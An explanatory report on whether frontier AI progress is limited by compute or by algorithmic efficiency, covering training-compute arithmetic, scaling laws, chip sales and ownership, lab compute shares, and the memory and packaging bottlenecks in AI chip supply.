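# Will frontier AI progress stay limited by compute or come to depend on efficiency?

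## What it means for AI progress to be limited by compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. They measure the total in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on a chip) and the rate in FLOP per second. More compute has generally meant better models. *AI scaling*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, describes scale as central to AI progress. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, have therefore bought compute so quickly that chipmakers, grid operators and builders now struggle to keep up.

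Developers can also make progress by finding better methods, which reach the same result with fewer operations. Measurements partly answer whether progress will stay limited by compute or come to depend on efficiency. But much of the answer depends on what people mean by "limited by compute", because they use the phrase for several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

### Where the compute goes

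AI developers use compute for training runs, experiments and inference. In a training run, chips process a huge body of text and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Experiments are the other research runs, which test ideas at small scale, produce synthetic training data, or train models that are never released. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, usually for a customer.

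Most public discussion of AI compute concerns training runs, but most of the money is spent on other uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. These estimates are rough because they rely on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. Only about a tenth of the R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese companies to check whether OpenAI was unusual. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training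 run does.

The split of compute between research and customers also varies. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and its own use of its Claude models took at least 66%.

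The final training run is therefore a poor measure of how much a company relies on compute. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion over the same period.

### What a training run costs and what it buys

A simple formula gives the approximate compute of a training run:

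C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the chunks of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads or writes one at a time. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about 4 more. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the formula as the common approximation, and *Skaling* (2026), a paper on the same subject, still uses it. Inference, or using the trained model, needs only the first 2 operations, so training takes about three times as much compute per token.

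Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴, FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the industry's reference chip, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run might get 30% of that in practice. The run would then take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or about 46 days on 1,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost a little over $2 million. Frontier runs are far bigger. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months.

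The formula is accurate enough for comparing training runs, but it ignores the extra operations that long texts require. In a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, N has to be the number of parameters each token uses.

A scaling law is an equation that relates the size of a training run to the quality of the model. Researchers fit it to the results of many runs and measure quality by the loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls as a power of each input. The exponent for data was 0.095, so if the model is large enough not to be the limit, ten times as much text lowers the loss by about 20%. These gains are dependable, but each further 20% cut in the remaining loss takes another tenfold increase in text.

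The best-known later version, the Chinchilla law of 2022, has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) explains that the second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Parameters and text share the compute budget C, so each value of C has a best split between them. The usual rule of thumb, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) takes as its baseline, is about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. That rule may need revising, because the best ratio fell as budgets grew in the runs that *Skaling* analysed.

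The 2020 paper implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and use almost twice as much text. The Chinchilla rule instead multiplies both by about 3.2. If the Chinchilla rule is right, a developer who switched to it got a lower loss from the same chips, which people in the field call a gain in efficiency.

Scaling laws predict loss, which is not the same as usefulness, and none of them gives the loss at which a model can repair a large program. The third term also assumes that more text is available, but *Fast and Simplex* calls the supply of good text an emerging bottleneck. Where text runs out, extra compute lowers loss by less than the equation predicts.

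### Effective compute

To put chips and methods on one scale, researchers multiply them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of capability, relative to a reference year. If this year's method needs a third of last year's compute for the same result, efficiency has tripled, and one chip can do what took three last year.

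Suppose compute grows 4x a year and efficiency 3x. These round numbers are close to some published estimates for past years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites 4.1x a year for the compute of notable models, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12x a year. Because the two rates multiply, calculating each one's share of the growth requires logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: log 4 + log 3 = log 12. Efficiency's share is log 3 / log 12, or 44%.

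Now let chips run short, so that compute grows only 2x a year, while researchers go on improving their methods at the old rate.

| Compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Efficiency's share | Effective compute doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 12x | 44% | 3.3 months |
| 2x | 3x | 6x | 61% | 4.6 months |
| no growth | 3x | 3x | 100% | 7.6 months |

In the second row, efficiency has become the main driver of progress, even though it is still improving at 3x a year. Its share rose only because compute growth slowed, and overall progress slowed too. A report that efficiency now accounts for most of the gains in AI is therefore compatible with compute being scarcer than ever. To show that efficiency was replacing compute, one would have to find efficiency improving faster than before. In this example, it would have to go from 3x to 6x a year to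 keep the total at 12x.

The example also assumes that the two factors are independent, which they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the gains it measured, on a log scale, to improvements whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, a slowdown in compute would slow efficiency gains too, and the 6x in the second row is too optimistic.

### Three things "compute-bound" can mean

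Calling AI progress compute-bound may mean that extra compute would speed it up more than extra amounts of any other input, such as researchers or data. In economic terms, compute is then the binding constraint, the scarcest input, and adding more of it would raise output now. This can be called the marginal claim because it is about the next unit of compute. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, came close to making it in September 2026 when he called finding enough computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*.

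Brown is in a position to know, though his job is also to buy compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a similar passage from Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company says its ability to build frontier models "depends on our access to enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a company can depend on compute without being limited by it if it already has as much as it can use.

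The best test of the marginal claim would change one input and hold the others fixed, for example by giving the same researchers twice as many chips, or by having twice as many researchers share the same chips. Company budgets are less direct evidence. Epoch AI has divided the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into R&D compute, other compute and staff, although it could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs. These figures are ambiguous, since a company may spend heavily on compute because it is very productive or just because it is expensive.

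A different, historical claim is that compute explains most of the progress so far. Testing it takes a long record of models, with the compute and capability of each, and a division of credit like the one in the table. The answer will vary with the period, as the table shows, and with whether an improvement that helps only in very large runs is credited to the idea or to the compute that made it useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* leans towards crediting the compute. The historical claim could be true even if the marginal claim is false, because compute may have produced most of the progress so far while good text or good ideas are what is scarce from here on.

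Another claim is that the labs with the most compute lead, which can be tested by comparing each lab's compute with the quality of its models at the same date. The strict version, in which the two rankings match exactly, does badly. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 were 1.7 million H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip) for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. Yet in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind the other two in agentic coding, where a model works through programming tasks on its own. The estimates are uncertain enough that Anthropic may have had more compute than DeepMind, so this counterexample is tentative.

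The evidence better supports a looser version of the claim, that the leaders all have far more compute than the companies further back. OpenAI has an R&D compute budget of $5 billion, compared with $141 million at MiniMax. But while compute helps a laboratory lead, a laboratory with a popular model also earns money and spends it on chips, as Anthropic did in 2026. A match between compute and rank would therefore not by itself show which came first.

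### Why a shortage may reach customers first

A compute shortage is likely to affect inference before training, partly because demand for inference is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4x a year, while demand for tokens grows about 10x. If both rates held, demand would nearly triple each year relative to supply.

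The demand figure comes from rough proxies, such as Google's token counts, and nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind it. Whether capacity was short at the end of 2025 also depended on the length of the requests. For brief requests, Epoch AI put capacity at up to 20 billion output tokens per second, against possible demand of 200 million to 4 billion. For very long requests, the kind that coding agents make, capacity was only about 500 million. Epoch AI's data from November 2026 show capacity for agentic work growing 4.6x in a year, which is above 3.4x but still well below 10x. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) observed in April that usage had grown faster than costs had dropped, so falling costs have not closed the gap either.

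Compute can also run short because demand is uneven. Training is continuous, whereas inference spikes when everyone is awake, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim put it in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Companies can't use idle chips at quiet times to answer questions that arrive at the peak. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so demand for a product that catches on quickly will exceed the chips available. In late March 2026 some heavy users of Claude complained that they were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic said that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. Heim thought companies preferred such limits to raising prices.

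The remaining reason is how companies choose to divide their compute. Anthropic's prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and the company admits that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, almost $7 for every dollar spent. The next dollar spent on serving would surely have earned less than that average. Even so, Anthropic could probably have sold more by moving chips over from research, and it kept at least two-thirds of its compute spending for research, training and its own use. Its willingness to give up sales is better evidence for the marginal claim than anything an executive says.

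Customers cannot absorb the shortage indefinitely, because their payments help buy the next round of chips. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a laboratory should spend comparable amounts on the two, provided it can trade one against the other without making the model worse. OpenAI moved in that direction between 2024 and 2025, when the share of its compute that went to R&D fell to about half, although its total spending on R&D compute still rose.

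## How fast AI compute is growing and who uses it

Chip companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number mainly from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it combines reported revenue with prices and analysts' reports, then checks the result against the shipment totals that Nvidia has occasionally disclosed. For Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain because they depend on indirect evidence.

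The institute converts different chip models into H100-equivalents so it can add them up. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. (This is about twice the rate in the earlier training example because chips usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones.) Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 H100-equivalents. In the first quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold roughly 521,000 B200s and 329,000 H100s and H200s, so the B200s supplied four times as much compute. Epoch AI prices a B200 at about $37,000, or $14,600 per H100-equivalent, and an H100 at $25,000. Falling prices per H100-equivalent let compute grow faster than spending.

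These figures measure theoretical compute. The conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, so the world's capacity to serve long requests can grow at a different rate than theoretical compute.

Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales of compute have grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x, which is a doubling every seven months. It describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales. In October 2026 it reported that quarterly sales had grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The two figures differ mainly because the longer period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about 6x. Nvidia's rose from about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 450,000 a year later, in the rush for chips that followed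 ChatGPT. That rush is over, so 2.5x is the better guide to growth over the next few years.

Growth may have slowed further since. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. Meanwhile, TPU sales were speeding up. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments doubled in the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

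Multiplying growth in spending by growth in compute per dollar gives a rough check on the 2.5x. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that chips have historically provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.2x a year (1.7 × 1.3). New compute grew 2.7x in 2025, when Nvidia's customers were switching to the B200 and its successor.

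### Why the total slows down after sales do

Quarterly chip sales add to the stock of chips in the world's data centres. In 2025 that stock tripled, growing at a faster rate than sales, but it can't keep growing faster than sales for long.

Suppose the stock grew by a factor r this year. Then a fraction 1 − 1/r of it is new. If sales grow by a factor g, next year's additions are g times as large as this year's, and the stock grows by

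r′ = 1 + g(1 − 1/r)

Subtracting g from both sides gives

r′ − g = (r − g)/r

So the gap between the stock's growth and the growth of sales shrinks each year, divided by the stock's own growth factor. Starting from a stock that tripled to 20 million in 2025, with sales growing 2.5x a year after that, the gap nearly vanishes in three years:

| Year | Sold in the year (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year's end (million) | Growth of the stock |
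|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.00x |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.67x |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 2.56x |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 345.0 | 2.52x |

The later rows illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast, because they assume that factories, power stations and builders can keep up. The slowdown is already visible. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, close to the 2.67x in the table, though both numbers come from the same sales data.

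Because of this lag, the compute stock would still grow 1.6x in 2027 and 1.4x in 2028 if sales stayed flat at the 2026 level. Epoch AI therefore does not expect progress to stop abruptly even if spending stops rising.

These totals include retired chips, but this hardly matters while sales grow quickly. The chips that Epoch AI counts for 2022 come to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents, so removing all of them would lower the 20 million total by only about 1.4%. If sales grow 2.5x a year, chips more than four years old make up 1/2.5⁴ of the stock, or under 3%. At 1.5x a year, they would make up about a fifth. An older Epoch AI estimate, from a period of slower growth, was that a generation of Nvidia chips falls below half of the company's cumulative compute about four years after its introduction.

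As long as growth is steady, retiring chips at a fixed age makes the stock smaller but does not change how fast it grows. Once sales level off, retirements slow growth because new chips start to replace old ones instead of adding to them. Owners who are short of electricity may also retire chips early, since newer chips use less power for the same computing capacity. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's sales data, an A100, the generation before the H100, draws about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, while the newer B200 draws about 475.

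### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five hyperscalers (companies that own very large cloud data centres) hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. By country, the United States has 72% of the compute sold since 2022 and China has about 10%.

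The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but they also use them to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents out a large share of its chips.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows exactly how long chips take to install, and therefore how many were running. If the delay is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running, and OpenAI's 1.7 million were 11% of them. If it is two quarters, 12 million were running and OpenAI's share was 14%. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported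 an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), an online explorer launched in September, gives more detailed estimates. The table also includes the figures for the end of 2024 from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Laboratory | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
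|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0x |

These figures are consistent with the May estimates. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together account for about 3.5 million, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million. All five laboratories account for 6.1 million, or 38% of the larger total, up from about 29% a year earlier, allowing for the same one-quarter delay. So more than half of the world's AI compute was probably still used outside these laboratories at the end of 2025. It ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, open-weight models (whose parameters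 anyone can download) and the products of smaller developers.

The explorer builds on the May work and uses much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Some rows are also much more certain than others. OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into compute, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips matched the mix that Nvidia was selling at about that time. Including its share of the server and other computing equipment, an H100 uses about 1,450 watts, while a chip in Nvidia's newer GB200 system uses about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much computing. With that mix, OpenAI's capacity comes to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of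 1.64 million.

Anthropic's row depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a rival, not a neutral source, and the figure looks high compared with Anthropic's reported cloud bill. Anthropic's bill was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while 1.4 gigawatts is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them by using more Amazon and Google hardware.

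The estimate in DeepMind's row involves more guesswork. Epoch AI starts from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes 69% of them were running, and attributes 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but Epoch AI had to judge how much of each half serves DeepMind. The interval is wide enough that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, or barely half as much.

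### Outgrowing the world's supply

Computing capacity at four of the five laboratories grew faster in 2025 than the world's stock of chips, which tripled, because those laboratories started with small shares of the stock and took larger ones. This reallocation needs no extra factories. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic extra capacity equal to almost a quarter of its fleet five months earlier, but it added nothing to the world's total because SpaceX's own AI laboratory had been using Colossus 1 until then.

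The limit on reallocation is easy to calculate. A laboratory with a share s of the total, which grows by a factor a each year while the total grows by b, reaches a share S after

t = log(S/s) / log(a/b) years

Take a laboratory with 12% of the world's compute, roughly OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. Let it go on growing 4x a year, OpenAI's approximate rate in 2024 and 2025, while the total grows 2.5x:

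| Year | World total | Laboratory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 | 250 | 48 | 19% |
| 2 | 625 | 192 | 31% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 768 | 49% |
| 4 | 3,906 | 3,072 | 79% |

The laboratory would have about half of the world's compute after three years and would need more than all of it in year five. Its growth has to fall towards 2.5x well before then. A laboratory with a 12% share can multiply its compute by at most 8.3 through reallocation, and only once. The realistic limit is lower because Google and Meta own about a third of the world's chips and have their own uses for them.

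Laboratories can outpace the growth of total compute for less time when several expand at once. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of working compute at the end of 2025. If both grew 4x a year while the total grew 2.5x, they would have half of it in a little over two years. In Epoch AI's own example, the pair starts at 20% and the total triples every year, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. Annual tripling looks optimistic given the slowdown in sales since 2024.

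Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend about $50 billion over the year, roughly triple its 2025 bill. Capacity should grow faster than spending as chips improve, although scarcity works against this by raising prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to limit it.

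The world's stock of AI compute could grow faster than 2.5x a year if the leading laboratories paid suppliers enough to build more, but the sums would soon become enormous. Once a laboratory could no longer gain compute through reallocation, it could keep growing 4x a year only if the world's stock did too, and sales would have to grow at the same rate. With chip performance per dollar improving 30% a year, spending would have to roughly triple annually. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion, almost 1% of the world's output, as a possible level of spending for 2027. Two years of tripling would bring it to about 9%. Epoch AI thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI itself sharply accelerated the economy.

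### How much room there is for larger training runs

A laboratory can also enlarge its biggest training runs by using chips from its other research instead of getting more. How much it can shift depends on how much of the research budget final runs already use. The shares given earlier, from about 10% at OpenAI to 22.6% at MiniMax, suggest that there is a lot of room, but this conclusion depends on how accurate those shares are.

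MiniMax's and Z.ai's total spending on research compute comes from their stock-market filings, so it is more certain than the cost of their final training runs, which Denain and Wu had to estimate. They converted each released model's FLOP into chip-hours and then dollars, as in the earlier training example, but used ranges instead of single values. They assumed that chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in the main phase of training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With these ranges, the highest cost estimate for a run is almost five times the lowest. They drew 50,000 random combinations of values to see how much the estimates varied. They also compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because companies pay for research some months before a model comes out.

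Much of MiniMax's higher figure comes from Hailuo 02, a video-generation model that cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two. The OpenAI estimate uses a similar comparison and puts the company's final runs at about $500 million. Three companies are a small sample, and none of these figures is precise, but final runs would still be a minority of the spending if they cost twice the central estimate.

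A laboratory could increase the total compute for its final runs fivefold by raising their share of its research compute from 10% to 50%, for instance by giving one run all of its research chips for six months. That equals 14 months of growth at 4x a year, or 21 months at 2.5x. A single run could grow by more than five times, since the 10% covers every model the company released. The chips would probably also sit idle less often.

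But laboratories use experiments to find out which methods deserve a large run, and a company that stopped them for half a year might use its enlarged run on an inferior design. A company that copies methods others have already tested should be able to skip more experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive. Like reallocation between companies, the shift from experiments to final runs can happen only once. After final runs reached half of the research budget, they could grow little faster than the budget itself.

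## Memory and chip packaging

Once laboratories can gain no more by reallocating existing chips, their compute grows only as fast as manufacturers supply new ones. In late 2024 the main bottleneck in making AI chips was probably packaging, which joins processors and memory in one unit. During 2025 the bottleneck became memory. In 2026 the memory shortage spread to ordinary servers, PCs and phones, and memory prices rose to roughly four times their level at the end of 2025.

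### How an AI chip is made

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, prints dozens of logic dies on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The leading AI chips use TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre processes, and Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $17,500 to $20,000. Typically 50% to 85% of the dies work. Large dies fail more often because each covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a flaw. Testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks.

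SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the other main part, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. TSMC joins the parts using a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

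A failed package wastes the logic die and the memory already attached to it. For a chip with a single logic die, the number of wafers a designer needs is therefore

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

If a wafer holds 60 dies, 70% of them work and 95% of packages succeed, the wafer produces 60 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 40, finished chips. TSMC's simpler version of CoWoS packaging succeeds 95% to 99% of the time. The version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, started with a lower success rate and improved through 2025.

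Server makers then mount the finished chips on boards with general-purpose processors, networking equipment and more memory. One rack of Nvidia's newest system holds 72 Rubin chips with up to 288 gigabytes of HBM each, more than 20 terabytes in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. The rack's general-purpose processors have their own, ordinary memory, and a shortage of either kind can delay the server.

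### Why HBM takes up so much factory capacity

A large model's parameters do not fit on the logic die, so the chip has to fetch them from memory repeatedly, and if memory is slow, it sits idle while it waits for data. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory in every computer, sits on separate modules with relatively few connections to the processor. HBM also uses DRAM, but its dies are stacked next to the logic die, with thousands of vertical connections running through them, so far more data can move at once, which matters most in inference.

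Stacking makes HBM hard to manufacture. The maker has to thin, align and bond the dies, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of 12 layers went on correctly 98% of the time, only 0.98¹², or 78%, of the stacks would work. The vertical connections also take up space that could hold memory cells, and each stack needs an extra base die that controls the others.

A wafer therefore yields many fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the "trade ratio" with DDR5, the current standard DRAM, at three to one, and Micron expected the ratio to rise with each generation of HBM. S&P Global (2026) reported that in June 2026 a Micron executive put it at more than three. Tom's Hardware puts it at about four.

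Suppose a factory can make 100 units of DDR5, and its owner moves 30% of the wafers to HBM. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, the factory now makes 70 units of DDR5 and 10 of HBM. It processes as many wafers as before but produces 20% fewer bits. A boom in AI chips can thus cause a shortage of memory for phones even if memory factories are growing.

### How much of the supply AI chips use

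To find out which component was limiting AI chip production, Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each went to the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In 2025 they took more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. A more detailed quarterly version of the estimate gives 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. In the first version, Epoch AI assumed that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip is sold, and in the quarterly version that it finishes them 10 weeks before.

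Epoch AI estimated demand by shifting its estimates of chip sales back to when the components were used, adding chips in stock, and multiplying the result by the amount of each component in each type of chip. It estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer, allowing for other manufacturers. For packaging supply, it drew a straight line between analysts' figures for TSMC's year-end capacity. For HBM supply, it used the market's dollar value, which Micron put at $35 billion in 2025.

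Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range and recalculated the shares many times with random values from those ranges. In about 5% of the draws for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced, which is impossible, but this is rare enough that the annual estimate looks reasonable. Quarterly estimates are less reliable. The one for HBM in late 2025 depends heavily on Nvidia's inventory, which the company doesn't disclose in detail.

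Other estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, put the four designers' share of HBM at about 95% in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 90%. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. The 2025 figures were further apart, with JP Morgan estimating 96,000 wafers for Google's supplier Broadcom and Epoch AI estimating 81,000 for Google's chips. These checks are not fully independent, because Epoch AI compared some of its packaging shares with figures from SemiWiki, which also supplied some of its capacity data.

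The study is good evidence that the chip designers could get more advanced logic production by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs, since they had only a tenth of it. They had much less room to do this with packaging and HBM because hardly anyone else was buying, so they had to wait for new capacity.

But AI's large share of the HBM market does not prove there was a shortage, since HBM has few other uses and AI designers would take nearly all of it even in a glut. The study's measure of HBM supply also measures sales, so it could not have detected idle production lines. Logic may not have been plentiful either, despite AI's small share of it, because Epoch AI notes that customers were using most of the advanced capacity. It expects that capacity to become a more serious bottleneck as Nvidia moves to the 3-nanometre process with Rubin.

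The study does not cover electricity or buildings, so it cannot show that components limited the amount of compute in use. Some of the components it counts went into chips that nobody was running. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers and awaiting export approval. Establishing that memory was the binding constraint would require evidence that buyers wanted more than they could get and would have used it.

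There is some evidence that advanced chip packaging and memory are in short supply. TSMC's chief executive repeatedly described CoWoS packaging as "sold out through 2025 and into 2026". All three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Customers would be unlikely to make such offers if they could get enough memory another way.

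### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show packaging easing as HBM tightened:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS capacity | Four designers' share of HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC expanded capacity quickly, from about 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, but it may return. Figures collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which implies that TSMC could package about 1.6 times as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025. For sales of compute to grow 2.5x, each wafer would have to hold about 1.6 times as much computing capacity as before.

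The four designers' share of HBM rose partly because Chinese buyers left the market. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, as customers there stocked up before new US export controls. Sales to China then fell sharply. Nvidia was also putting more memory in each chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, an H200 has 141 and a B300 has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the market doubled.

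Memory also became a larger part of what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on components in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges for those shares are 48–56% and 60–67%. If every cost is wrong in the least favourable direction at once, they widen to 42–62% and 54–73% and overlap. A rise is likely, but its size is uncertain. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

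These costs were still small compared with the price of a chip. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200 cost about $3,480, while even the older H100 sold for around $25,000. Nvidia could therefore pay far more for memory without raising its own prices. Phone makers couldn't, which helps explain why memory makers shifted their wafers to making memory for AI chips.

### Prices and allocations in 2026

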